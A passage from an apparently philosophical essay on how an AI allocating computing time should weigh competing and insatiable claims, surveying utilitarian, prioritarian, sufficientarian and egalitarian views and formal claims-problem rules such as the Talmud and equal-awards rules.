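A utilitarian can reject premise 4. Parfit quotes an early example from a writer named Mackaye, who compared sentient beings to boilers. Mackaye thought justice requires choosing the beings that are best at converting resources into happiness, just as an engineer picks the boiler that gets the most steam from its coal. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries came to exist, we ought to give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They instead prefer a compromise that leaves humans a small share of a very large total.

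The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* makes the conclusion seem less strange by arguing that people everywhere have always given priority to their own utility monsters. Our treatment of animals fits this description, but it may only show that people will accept sacrifices made by others. Nozick used the same comparison to argue that animals deserve better.

Chappell offers a better reason to reconsider premise 4. In a paper also called *Negative Utility Monsters*, he imagines a monster that starts out in immense suffering. Suppose someone in agony has a well-being of −100 and gains 1 from each unit of computing time, so that all 100 units would end the agony. Giving this person everything seems right, even though Ana and Ben would get nothing. The utilitarian rule also gives this person everything, as it does the monster in Nozick's case, because they gain more from each unit than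 anyone else does.

The example shows that people do not always object when one party takes everything because it gains the most, but not that they are wrong to object to Nozick's monster, whose life is already wonderful. Chappell suggests in *Num Nums* (2021), a post about the paper, that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, may explain both reactions.

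### Extra weight for the worse off

A prioritarian transforms each person's well-being with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root or a logarithm, and then adds up the results. Suppose two people share 100 units of a resource, and both start with no well-being. Each unit adds 1 point to the first person's well-being or 1,000 to the second's, however many units they already have. A utilitarian would give all 100 units to the second person.

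A prioritarian stops moving units to the second person when one more would count equally for either of them. If someone gains e from each unit and has x units, their well-being is ex. With the square root, the value of a further unit is half the square root of e/x, which is the same for both people when their units are proportional to what they gain from each one. The second person therefore gets 1,000 times as many units as the first, or about 99.9 units to the first person's 0.1.

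With a logarithm, the value of a further unit is 1/x, whatever e is, so each person gets 50. The logarithm protects the first person completely, but only because it makes the difference between their gains irrelevant. They would still get 50 units each if the second person gained a million times as much. A prioritarian who finds both answers too extreme can choose a curve in between, but giving priority to the worse off does not determine which one.

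Prioritarianism offers even less protection when the choice is about who will exist. It gives extra weight to people who are badly off in the outcome being assessed, and someone who never exists is not badly off. Suppose the resources for one happy human life, with a well-being of 100, could instead support ten digital minds with a well-being of 10,000 each. If well-being counts by its square root, the human life counts for 10 and the digital minds count for 100 each, or 1,000 in total. The future with the digital minds in place of the human is therefore better by this measure, and the same is true of every further replacement until there are no humans left. Capping the well-being that counts at the best human level would not change this, because ten lives at that level still count for more than one.

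Shulman and Bostrom discuss resisting this with the philosopher Jan Narveson's argument that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On this view, the digital minds' future happiness gives us no reason to create them. Taken strictly, however, the view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that someone can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. In any case, Narveson's principle concerns only whether to create super-beneficiaries. Once they exist, they are people we could make happier, and their claims compete with everyone else's.

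### Extra weight for groups

Group prioritarianism, a newer view, applies the curve to each group's total well-being. If digital minds already have an enormous amount of well-being, further gains to them count for little, so keeping some humans can be better than replacing them. The arithmetic is the same as for two people. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, humanity gets about 0.1% of all resources under a square-root curve and half under a logarithmic one.

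These shares depend heavily on what counts as a group:

| Groups | Humans' share with a square root | Humans' share with a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and digital minds | 0.1% | 50% |
| Humans and ten groups of digital minds | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two groups of humans and one of digital minds | 0.2% | 67% |
| Everyone in one group | 0% | 0% |

If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism. A defender might say that a group counts only if belonging to it explains a large difference in well-being, which would rule out grouping people by the first letter of their surnames. That still leaves many possible groupings. Two kinds of digital mind might differ from each other more than either differs from us, and the logarithm would then reduce humanity's share from half to a third. We could choose the groups by asking which divisions of resources seem fair, but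 an AI could use that method only if it already knew which division was fair.

Comparing societies with different groups also produces strange results. Suppose a society has a total well-being of 1,000, whose square root is about 32. If it begins to oppress its bald members slightly, they might become a separate group with a total of 490, leaving 500 for everyone else. The square roots of these totals add up to about 44, so the oppression seems to have made the world better. A group prioritarian can avoid this by refusing to compare populations that contain different groups. But then they can't say that the oppression made things worse, or whether a world of humans and digital minds is better than a world of humans alone.

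Even with fixed groups, group prioritarianism can favour people who are already very well off. Suppose there are ten royals with a well-being of 1,000 each and a trillion poor people with a well-being of 1 each. The royals' total is 10,000, while the poor's total is a trillion. If the view takes the square root of each group's total, a small benefit to one of the royals counts 10,000 times as much as the same benefit to one of the poor. Group prioritarianism protects small, inefficient groups from large, efficient ones, which would benefit humans if they were the small group, but it also protects a tiny elite from the masses.

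### Helping the worst off first

Maximin, the strongest protection against Nozick's monster, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. A refinement called leximin uses anything left over to help the next worst off, and so on. If a monster already has a well-being of 100 while Ana and Ben have none, leximin gives Ana her 10 units and Ben his 30 before the monster gets anything, however much the monster would gain.

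However, maximin can give everything to the person who is worst off. Suppose Dan has a painful disease and a well-being of −100. Each unit of computing time spent looking for treatments raises his well-being by only 0.01. All 100 units would raise it to −99, and he would still be the worst off, so maximin gives him all of them. If the AI instead gave Ana and Ben the 40 units they need, Dan would get 60 and have a well-being of −99.4. Maximin forbids this, even though Dan would lose only 0.4 and the other two would gain a combined 2.

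The table compares the two rules when one more person joins Ana and Ben, who both start with a well-being of 0:

| Who joins | Starting well-being | Gain per unit | Units under utilitarianism | Units under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monster | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 60 |
| Chappell's negative monster | −100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Dan | −100 | 0.01 | 60 | 100 |

If the stock were large enough, Dan would not take all of it, because 10,000 units would bring him level with Ana and Ben. But suppose the treatments could never raise him above −50 and each unit only brought him a little closer. He would then use up any finite stock. A bounded utility function like this did little harm under the utilitarian rule, because the gains soon became tiny. Under maximin, a person with such a function takes everything if he stays the worst off and each unit still helps him slightly. Leximin gives the same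 result, because the next person's welfare counts only when Dan's can't be raised any further.

Prioritarianism can avoid both problems with suitable weights. If a benefit to Dan counts twice as much as the same benefit to Ana or Ben, each of his units is worth 0.02, and he gets the 60 units that the others can't use. If it counts five times as much, each is worth 0.05, so Ana still gets 10 units, Dan gets 90 and Ben gets none. If it counts more than ten times as much, Dan gets everything.

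The weight for someone at the monster's level must also be low enough to protect Ben. A monster that gains 0.2 from each unit gets Ben's 30 units unless a benefit to it counts less than a sixth as much as the same benefit to him. If it gained 2 from each unit, the weight would have to be below a sixtieth. A designer can find weights that give sensible answers in any one of these cases, but the same weights will always fail for some more efficient monster or some patient who is harder to help.

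## Needs, expensive tastes and the strength of a claim

The rules in the previous section weigh how much each person gains and how well off they already are, whatever they want the resource for. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher Scanlon (1975) argued that the purpose matters too. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about food, but he has a weaker claim to strangers' help with building it than with getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would take the same resources.

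Scanlon called a standard for comparing claims subjective if it depended only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He thought our ordinary judgments of urgency were objective. An objective standard of urgency would put Ben's mother's heart monitor before Ana's holiday photographs, which range normalisation put first because they needed fewer units. One person's wants can also support claims of different strengths. If Cora needs five units to run a medical device and would like the rest for a hobby, she has an urgent claim only to the first five, even though her preference has no limit.

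The weak point of the objective standard is its justification. Scanlon himself called the reasons for using such a standard inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, we said that people owe each other food because hunger is urgent, and that hunger is urgent because it is the kind of problem people owe each other help with.

### Wants that reach beyond a person's own life

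Many desires have little to do with the well-being of the person who has them. Scanlon's later lecture *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) gives the example of someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. Fulfilling this desire does not improve the person's life, unless they are an astronomer whose life's work depends on it. Similarly, someone who admires a stranger's struggle may want her to succeed, but is no better off if she does.

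This matters for Cora's claim if her preference comes from total utilitarianism. She may want distant galaxies to be full of happy people long after her death, and a smaller share of computing time would then do more harm to her cause than to her own life. The cause may still deserve resources, but that depends on whether it is a good cause, which Ana and Ben can dispute. They can't dispute Ben's mother's need for her monitor in the same way.

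Scanlon does count success in a person's main aims as part of their well-being, provided the aims are worth pursuing. If the cause is Cora's life's work, she has a personal stake in making some progress on it. That stake is probably limited, because one person can take part in only so much, even though the cause could absorb any amount of resources.

### Expensive tastes

Some wants are plainly about a person's own life but still seem to give that person no claim to a larger share. The legal philosopher Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, describes a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to enter politics, one is a poet with humble needs and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants them all to have equal welfare, he should leave extra money to both the blind child and the playboy, though of these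 two only the blind child seems to have a claim to it. Dworkin thought the politician and the sculptor fell somewhere in between.

Equal welfare especially favors people who want a great deal. Suppose Cora wants 1,000 units and the AI gives everyone the same fraction of what they want. That fraction is about 9.6%, so Ana gets just under 1 unit, Ben just under 3 and Cora 96. If Cora wanted 10,000 units, Ana would get a tenth of a unit.

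Dworkin's example of Jack and Jill shows what is wrong with this. They have equal resources and enjoy their daily lives equally. Jack believes that with enough resources he could explain the origin of the universe, so he rates his present life at a small fraction of what it could be. Jill thinks nobody can explain it and has no comparable dream. Dworkin sees no reason to take anything from Jill, because they differ in what they believe would be possible, not in how their lives are going.

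He argues that a difference in what people can reasonably regret might justify a transfer, but that nobody can reasonably regret not having had an unfairly large share. We therefore need to know what a fair share is before we can tell whether Jack is badly off. We can't avoid this by asking how much Jack would still regret if he had another million dollars, because to decide whether that regret was reasonable, we would have to ask how he would feel with two million, and so on forever. Likewise, Cora's disappointment at having only 40 units is no evidence that 40 is too few.

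Dworkin proposed equalising resources instead. According to Pomona College's course notes, he imagines an auction that leaves nobody preferring another person's share to their own. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises the theory as requiring shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People can become richer by saving or by choosing cheaper pleasures, but not merely by being born with more valuable talents. Cora could spend all her purchasing power on computing time, but wanting more time would not give her more purchasing power.

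John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped this debate, reached a similar conclusion by appealing to people's responsibility for their ends. He compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought that giving the second person more would treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires", when they help to form their own ends. He therefore measured people's shares in primary goods such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect.

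### Tastes that nobody chose

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) finds Rawls's argument about expensive tastes hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls doubted that society should reward people for trying hard, because natural ability and good fortune affect how hard they try. Cohen asks why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, when people who are partly responsible for their tastes must bear the full cost of them.

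Cohen thinks people should bear the cost of their choices, and that equality requires compensating them for bad luck. Dworkin's character Louis needs old claret and plovers' eggs to be as happy as other people. Both philosophers would refuse to subsidise him, but Cohen's reason is that Louis deliberately acquired these tastes. Paul, by contrast, loves photography and can't afford it, while Fred loves fishing and easily can. Paul has always hated fishing, and photography costs more partly because fewer people share his interest in it. Under Dworkin's rule Paul gets nothing extra, since he could go fishing as cheaply as Fred, but Cohen would subsidise his photography.

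Cohen supports this with the example of a man who can move his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Cohen thinks that, since the man has full use of his arms, the reason to pay for the medicine must be the pain itself. If so, egalitarians already care about some differences in welfare as well as in resources, and it is hard to explain why pain should count and Paul's frustration should not.

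Dworkin answered that tastes belong to the person rather than to their circumstances, except for cravings the person wishes they didn't have. People do not usually regard their convictions about what makes life worthwhile as a misfortune. Cohen replied that a lover of Alban Berg's music can be glad of the taste and still call it bad luck that the concerts are expensive.

In a later reply, Dworkin argued that Cohen's position collapses into equal welfare, which both of them reject. Louis may have chosen to cultivate his palate, but he did so because he already wanted a refined life, and he never chose to want that. If we trace any choice back far enough, we reach a preference the person didn't choose. Cohen had partly answered this in his 1989 article, where he argued that choices are more or less genuine and compensation can vary accordingly. An AI would struggle to apply this because it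 would have to work out how freely each stakeholder came to want what they want.

Cohen later gave up part of his view. According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), he came to hold that even a chosen expensive taste deserves compensation if it rests on a judgment about what is valuable, because it is unreasonable to expect people not to develop such tastes. That would strengthen the case for compensating Cora if she holds her view sincerely. But no finite number of units would make up her shortfall, so compensating her could take everything Ana and Ben have. Cohen allows other values, including everyone else's welfare, to limit his principle, but he does not specify those limits.

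### Principles that can be completely fulfilled

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called a moral principle satiable if people can completely fulfil it, and insatiable if they can always fulfil it to a higher degree. As Edward explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* (2022), Raz thought that the principle of making people happy is satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure is not. He criticised utilitarians for confusing the two, and held that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable.

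A satiable principle can apply to a person with insatiable preferences. "Meet everyone's needs" requires only a limited amount for Cora, however much more she would like. This does not dismiss her, because the same limit applies to everyone else.

Edward objects that Raz's later work is inconsistent with this. Raz discussed a lifeguard who can save either three drowning people or two, but not all five. He argued that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should save three because that comes closer to doing so. Edward argues that if morality can demand the impossible, Raz can't rule out demands that nobody could ever completely fulfil. The objection seems to confuse demands that only circumstances prevent someone from fulfilling with demands that have no upper limit. Saving all five would completely fulfil the lifeguard's duty, but no amount of pleasure would be the maximum. Similarly,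 an AI with only 20 units can't meet Ben's need for 30, but the need is still limited.

Following a satiable principle can still use up all the resources. If meeting needs always came first, Dan, the patient whom each unit barely helped, would get the whole stock, as he did under maximin. Raz also described his fundamental principles as diminishing, meaning that the reasons they give weaken as we come closer to fulfilling them. That limits the claim of someone who is nearly well, but Dan's need stays great because each unit does little for him. An AI would therefore also have to consider how much good each unit does.

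### Having enough

Sufficientarianism applies the idea of a satiable principle to distribution. Harry Frankfurt introduced it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), where he argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. If they do, it does not matter whether some have more. In one example, ten people share 40 units of food or medicine, and each needs five to survive. Dividing the units equally gives each person four, so everyone dies, while giving five each to eight people saves those eight.

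For Frankfurt, a person has enough when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* notes that this point may differ between people with different aims and circumstances. Cora can have enough in this sense even though her preference has no satiation point, because she may welcome another unit and still have no reason to be discontented without it.

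Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose enough means 10 units, one person has 9, another has 3, and the AI has one unit left. If the AI wants as many people as possible to have enough, it gives the unit to the person with 9. If the designer had set the threshold at 12, the unit couldn't bring either person up to it, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either. *Why not More Equality?* describes a further objection from egalitarians, who think inequality needs a special justification, such as people's choices or efforts. Sufficientarians accept inequality above the threshold without one.

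One reply is to let the strength of a claim depend on how far a person is below the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the people with 9 and 3 units have shortfalls of 1 and 7. With a threshold of 12, their shortfalls are 3 and 9. Either way, the last unit goes to the person with 3. The designer no longer has to find the exact threshold, because anyone close to it has only a weak claim. This is similar to the prioritarian idea of helping the worse off first, except that a person's claim gets no extra weight once they have enough.

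Other replies defend the threshold itself. *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* argues that inequalities which still seem important above the threshold are really cases in which someone does not have enough. Defining sufficiency as freedom from duress gives the threshold a meaning, but the argument may also move the threshold whenever an inequality looks bad. Nielsen (2017), in *Tilstrækkelighed og retfærdig fordeling*, distinguishes theories with several thresholds from hybrid ones that combine sufficiency with other principles. A hybrid seems unavoidable for the AI. If Ana, Ben and Cora all have enough after receiving 50 units between them, sufficiency alone gives no guidance on the other 50, and throwing them away would be wasteful.

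### People who ask for too little

Besides giving too much to people who want a lot, an AI could give too little to people who have learned not to ask for more. Suppose Ben has received five units a day for years and now says that five is all he wants, though he could use 30. An AI that accepted this would give him five, Ana 10 and Cora 85. Cora would receive 25 extra units because Ben had been deprived in the past.

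Jon Elster analysed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. He distinguished this kind of adaptation from deliberately changing one's own desires, as someone might by taking up a simple life.

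Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in India were particularly deprived in health and nutrition. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme informed them. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in social life.

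Cohen makes a related point with Tiny Tim, who is cheerful but can't walk. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without checking whether he was miserable. An AI that measured only satisfaction would have no reason to help him.

An AI that corrects for adaptation risks overriding people who really are content. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey turned down the largest prizes, and it would be insulting to assume that they had all given up hope. The AI can at least tell Ben what is available, let him try 30 units for a week, and ask again. If he still wants only five, it should believe him. For some goods this won't be enough, and the AI would need to offer everyone an objective minimum, whether or not they ask.

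### Filtering preferences

Some preferences may deserve no weight at all. Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. Rawls similarly held that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others has no claim in justice.

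*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) explains why theories based on satisfying wants need a filter. If we look only at utilities, we can't distinguish between the benefit a starving person gets from being better fed and the benefit he gets from having his sadism indulged. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses filtering out several other kinds of preference, including political, moral and even altruistic ones. Dworkin considered leaving out political preferences about how much other people should have, and impersonal ones such as the wish to conserve beauty that one will never see.

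A filter against malice would stop the AI from destroying Ben's units to please a rival who wanted him to have less. It would not restrain Cora, who wishes nobody harm. Removing all impersonal preferences would exclude her moral view, but it would also exclude someone's modest wish for one rare orchid to survive. What a preference is about is separate from whether it has a limit, so a designer who wants to restrain Cora should not use a content filter as a disguised way to do it.

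### A test for arbitrary dismissal

These arguments suggest two questions about any reason for giving a preference less weight. Would someone accept the reason if they did not know which preferences were their own? And does the AI apply it equally to different kinds of project? Suppose a religious mission wants to translate scripture into every dialect, a scientific programme wants to map every galaxy it can detect, and a collector wants to restore every old recording of a song. In practice, each could always use more computing time.

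| Reason for giving less | Does it apply equally to all three? | Would someone accept it without knowing their own preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| They would still want more afterwards | Yes | No, because it could leave them with nothing while units sat idle |
| Someone else needs the units to stay alive | Yes | Probably |
| It is only a hobby | No | No, unless the designer can say what makes a hobby matter less |
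| They took it up knowing what it would cost | Only if each of them did | Disputed, as Cohen and Dworkin show |
| Its purpose is to hurt someone | Yes, though none of the three has such a purpose | Yes |

The first reason also fails a related test. *Consistency between taste* proposes imagining that everyone shared one person's tastes. If everyone had Cora's tastes, an AI that ignored insatiable preferences would leave all 100 units unused, even though everyone wanted them.

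Hiding people's preferences from them does not settle every disagreement. A believer might say that if they turned out to have a mission from God, they would want it to come before anyone's life, including their own. The designer can answer that the other two could say the same of their projects, and that people who disagree about religion can still agree that everyone needs to stay alive. That is a reason to give survival priority, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the mission is more important.

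The test also cannot produce a division by itself. If the person behind the veil maximised expected utility, they would have to compare Cora's utility with Ana's, which would bring back the arbitrary weights from the first section. But the test can give a reason that applies to everybody for putting Ben's 30 units for the heart monitor first. That leaves 70 units for Ana's photographs and Cora's project, neither of which is urgent.

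## Rules for dividing a finite stock among competing claims

If Ben's heart monitor comes first, the AI still has 70 units to divide between Ana and Cora. If nobody's life depends on the computing time, it has all 100 to divide among the three. Economists call this a claims problem, in which people's claims on a stock, called the estate, add up to more than the estate. A division rule uses the claims and the estate to set each person's award. Each award must be between zero and the person's claim, and the awards must add up to the estate.

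Societies have faced claims problems since antiquity, but Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) dates their formal study to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. The subject has grown quickly enough to fill Thomson's 504-page textbook, *How to Divide When There Isn't Enough* (2019). The standard rules need no utility functions, so an AI can use them without deciding how many of Cora's units are worth one of Ana's.

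### The contested garment

The Mishnah, the code of Jewish law on which the Talmud comments, describes two people holding a garment. If each claims all of it, they split it equally. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the person who claims all of it gets three quarters. The usual explanation is that the person who claims half concedes the other half, so they split only the disputed half equally.

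A more puzzling passage concerns a man who leaves three widows with marriage contracts for 100, 200 and 300. The Mishnah gives these divisions:

| Estate | Widow with a claim of 100 | Widow with a claim of 200 | Widow with a claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The top row is an equal division, the bottom row is proportional to the claims, and the middle row is neither. According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, people wrote about the underlying method for 1,500 years before the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler solved the problem convincingly in the 1980s. They showed that any two widows share their combined award in the same way as the two people share the garment. When the estate is 200, for example, the widows with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The widow claiming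 100 concedes the other 25 to the widow claiming 200, and they split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. Every claims problem has exactly one division with this property. The political scientist Marek Kaminski later showed how to build glassware that produces this division when someone pours in an amount of liquid equal to the estate.

### Four rules

Let c be a person's claim, C the total of all claims, and E the estate. In the last three rules, λ is whatever number makes the awards add up to E.

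- *Proportional.* Each person gets c × E/C, which is the same fraction of every claim.
- *Constrained equal awards.* Each person gets the smaller of c and λ. Everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed.
- *Constrained equal losses.* Each person gets c − λ, or nothing if that is negative. Everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody loses more than they claimed.
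- *Talmud.* If E is at most half of C, each person gets the smaller of c/2 and λ. If E is more than half of C, each person gets the larger of c/2 and c − λ. This rule gives Aumann and Maschler's solution.

Thomson traces the proportional rule to Aristotle, and the equal awards and equal losses rules to the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (Gallo and Klaus, 2024) mentions rationing toilet paper during a shortage as an everyday use of equal awards.

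To apply any of these rules, the AI has to express Cora's preference as a claim. She has no satiation point, but she can't receive more than the whole estate, so the AI can treat her as claiming all 100 units. Ana claims 10 and Ben 30, for a total of 140. The table lists the awards to Ana, Ben and Cora, in that order, for these claims and for the case where Cora claims 1,000 units instead.

| Rule | Cora claims 100 | Cora claims 1,000 |
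|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.1, 21.4, 71.4 | 1.0, 2.9, 96.2 |
| Equal awards | 10, 30, 60 | 10, 30, 60 |
| Equal losses | 0, 15, 85 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Talmud | 5, 15, 80 | 5, 15, 80 |

When Cora claims 100, the claims exceed the estate by 40 units. Splitting this shortage equally would take 13⅓ units from each person, which is more than Ana claimed, so under equal losses Ana loses her whole claim of 10, and Ben and Cora lose 15 each. Under the Talmud rule, everyone first gets half their claim, which takes 70 units. The other 30 go to Cora because she is still the furthest from her full claim.

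Raising Cora's claim to 1,000 doesn't change what she wants or what she could do with 100 units, but the proportional rule now gives her about 96 units and the equal-losses rule gives her all 100. This is capture again, caused by an arbitrary number in her claim instead of one in her utility scale.

### Cutting claims down to the estate

Equal awards and the Talmud rule resist this because the part of a claim above the estate doesn't affect the awards they give. Claims truncation reduces any claim larger than the estate to the size of the estate, and a rule is truncation-invariant if this never changes the awards. An AI that uses either of the other two rules can truncate the claims first. In an example from Gallo and Klaus, three researchers claim 2, 6 and 22 from a budget of 15. Equal losses gives the whole budget to the researcher who claims 22. Truncating that claim to 15 changes the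 awards to 0, 3 and 12.

*On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (Branzei, Dall'Aglio and Tijs, 2012) restates a theorem by Curiel, Maschler and Tijs that offers a justification for truncation. Suppose we measure a group's bargaining position by what would be left after everyone outside the group received their full claims. Ana and Ben's position is zero, because Cora's claim would use up all 100 units, and it is still zero if she claims 1,000. The theorem shows that the truncation-invariant rules are exactly those that depend only on these positions. On this measure, Cora doesn't strengthen her case by raising her claim from 100 to 1,000.

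Truncation is harder to defend when the claims are debts. If a bankrupt firm has $100 left and owes Ben $100 and Cora $1,000, both equal awards and the Talmud rule give them $50 each. Cora can reasonably complain that she lent ten times as much. But if they were claiming computing time, Cora's larger claim would only mean that she wants more, and Dworkin's arguments about expensive tastes suggest that this doesn't entitle her to a larger share.

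A designer who wants large claims to count for something can still limit their effect. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, studies a family of rules that runs from equal awards through the proportional rule to equal losses. A number θ sets the position in the family, and each award x satisfies

e^(θx) − 1 = λ(e^(θc) − 1),

with the same λ for everyone. The proportional rule corresponds to θ = 0, where the formula needs a limit. If θ is negative, e^(θc) gets close to zero as the claim grows, so a huge claim has almost the same effect as a merely large one. With θ = −0.01, Cora gets about 69 units if she claims 100 and about 79 if she claims 1,000, and claiming a million would barely help her further. If θ is zero or positive, a large enough claim gets her nearly everything. But choosing θ reintroduces a judgement about scale, because the same θ can give different proportions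 if the claims and the estate all become ten times larger.

### Larger and smaller stocks

If Cora always claims the whole stock, her claim grows with it. The next table again lists the awards to Ana, Ben and Cora in that order.

| Stock | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5, 15, 20 | 10, 15, 15 | 0, 15, 25 | 5, 15, 20 |
| 100 | 7.1, 21.4, 71.4 | 10, 30, 60 | 0, 15, 85 | 5, 15, 80 |
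| 1,000 | 9.6, 28.8, 961.5 | 10, 30, 960 | 0, 15, 985 | 5, 15, 980 |

A larger stock never helps Ana under equal losses or the Talmud rule. Cora claims the whole stock and the other two claim another 40 units between them, so the claims always exceed the stock by 40. Equal losses would give Ana nothing even out of a million units. With truncation, Cora's award doesn't depend on the size of her demand, but the others may still get less than they need.

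Equal awards does much better than range normalisation. With 1,000 units, it satisfies both Ana and Ben, and with 40 it gives Cora 15, whereas range normalisation gave her nothing. It also works if Ben turns out to need 90 of the 100 units, giving Ana 10 and Ben and Cora 45 each.

An AI that divides computing time every day could also compensate people for past shortfalls. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) adds each person's past shortfalls to their present claim, applies an ordinary rule, and then adjusts the awards so that nobody gets more than they claim today. If the AI does this with the Talmud rule and has 100 units a day, Ana, Ben and Cora get 5, 15 and 80 on the first day, 7.5, 22.5 and 70 on the second, and 8.75, 26.25 and 65 on the third. The awards keep moving towards 10, 30 and 60, the equal awards division. Under equal losses, the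 same procedure never helps Ana. She gets nothing every day because her shortfall grows by 10 units a day while Ben's and Cora's each grow by 15.

### Dagan's characterisation

Truncation invariance is also part of an argument for equal awards over the Talmud rule. Dagan (1996), in *New Characterizations of Old Bankruptcy Rules*, calls it "independence of irrelevant claims". He proved that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies it together with two other conditions:

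- *Equal treatment of equals.* People with equal claims get equal awards.
- *Composition up.* If the estate arrives in two parts, dividing the first part and then dividing the second among the unmet claims gives the same result as dividing everything at once.

The example shows why these conditions leave only one possible division:

1. Suppose the AI starts with only 10 units. Truncation reduces every claim to 10, so equal treatment gives each person 3⅓.
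2. Ana still wants 6⅔. If the AI next divides 6⅔ units, truncation again makes the claims equal, and everyone gets 2²⁄₉.
3. Each further round, of the size of Ana's remaining claim, cuts that claim by a third. The rounds add up to 30 units, by which point all three people have 10.
4. Ana drops out. The same reasoning makes Ben and Cora share the next 40 units equally, so each of them has 30.
5. Ben drops out, and Cora receives the last 30 units. The awards are 10, 30 and 60.

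Composition up is a reasonable requirement for an AI whose resources arrive in batches. Suppose it receives 40 units in the morning and 60 in the afternoon. The Talmud rule would give Ana 5 units in the morning and 2.5 toward her remaining claim of 5 in the afternoon, for a total of 7.5. If all 100 units arrived together, she would receive only 5. Whoever controlled the deliveries could therefore influence the division without changing the total stock or anyone's claim.

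Thomson describes another result, by Herrero and Villar, that relies on a condition with more obvious moral appeal. Suppose we reduced every claim larger than Ben's to the size of his. If the stock could then satisfy everyone, Ben should receive his full claim. With 100 units, the reduced claims are 10, 30 and 30, so he should get all 30. With 40 units, the reduced claims still total 70, so the condition doesn't guarantee Ben anything, though it does guarantee Ana her 10. Equal awards is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and composition down, which requires that if the stock turns out to be smaller than announced, treating the promised awards as claims gives the same division as starting again. If the AI promises awards of 10, 30 and 60 and then finds only 40 units, both methods give 10, 15 and 15.

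This condition lets the AI explain the division to Cora. Ben gets everything he asked for because the stock is large enough to give each person that much, or their full claim if it is smaller. Cora can't have everything she asked for because the others would then get nothing. The AI could give the same explanation to a satiable person who needed 1,000 units.

The AI can relax equal treatment if some claims are more urgent. Schlegel shows that rules can satisfy both composition conditions and still meet one class of claims in full before the next class gets anything. If the AI puts Ben's heart monitor first and uses equal awards for everything else, Ben gets 30 of the 40 units, and Ana and Cora get 5 each. Someone would still have to justify the priority, which was the aim of the arguments about urgency.

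### A guaranteed minimum

Under equal awards, each person gets at least the smaller of their claim and an equal share of the estate. If n people share an estate E and λ were less than E/n, the awards would add up to less than E even if everyone received λ. So λ must be at least E/n, and anyone who gets less than λ has received their full claim.

With 100 units and three people, an equal share is 33⅓ units. The guarantee therefore gives Ana the 10 units she needs and Ben the 30 he needs, which leaves 60 for Cora. In this case the guarantee determines the entire division, so any rule that included it would give the same awards. If Ben needs 90 units instead, the guarantee gives him and Cora only 33⅓ each, and the remaining 23⅓ have to be divided on other grounds.

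Thomson also discusses a weaker guarantee, proposed by Moreno-Ternero and Villar, that each person gets at least 1/n of their truncated claim. Under it, Ana gets at least 3⅓ units and Ben at least 10. The Talmud rule meets this guarantee. The proportional rule does not when Cora claims 1,000 units, and neither does the equal-losses rule, which gives Ana nothing.

The equal-share guarantee depends on how many other people claim the resource, not on how strongly they want it or how much they ask for. If a second person with Cora's preferences joins, Ana still gets 10 units and Ben 30, while each insatiable person gets 30. If a third joins, Ana keeps her 10, but the remaining 90 units are split among four people, so Ben gets only 22.5. Ana starts to lose units when there are nine insatiable people. Equal awards therefore protects satiable people from any one insatiable person but not from many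 of them, which gives people a reason to split one claim into several.

### Several resources

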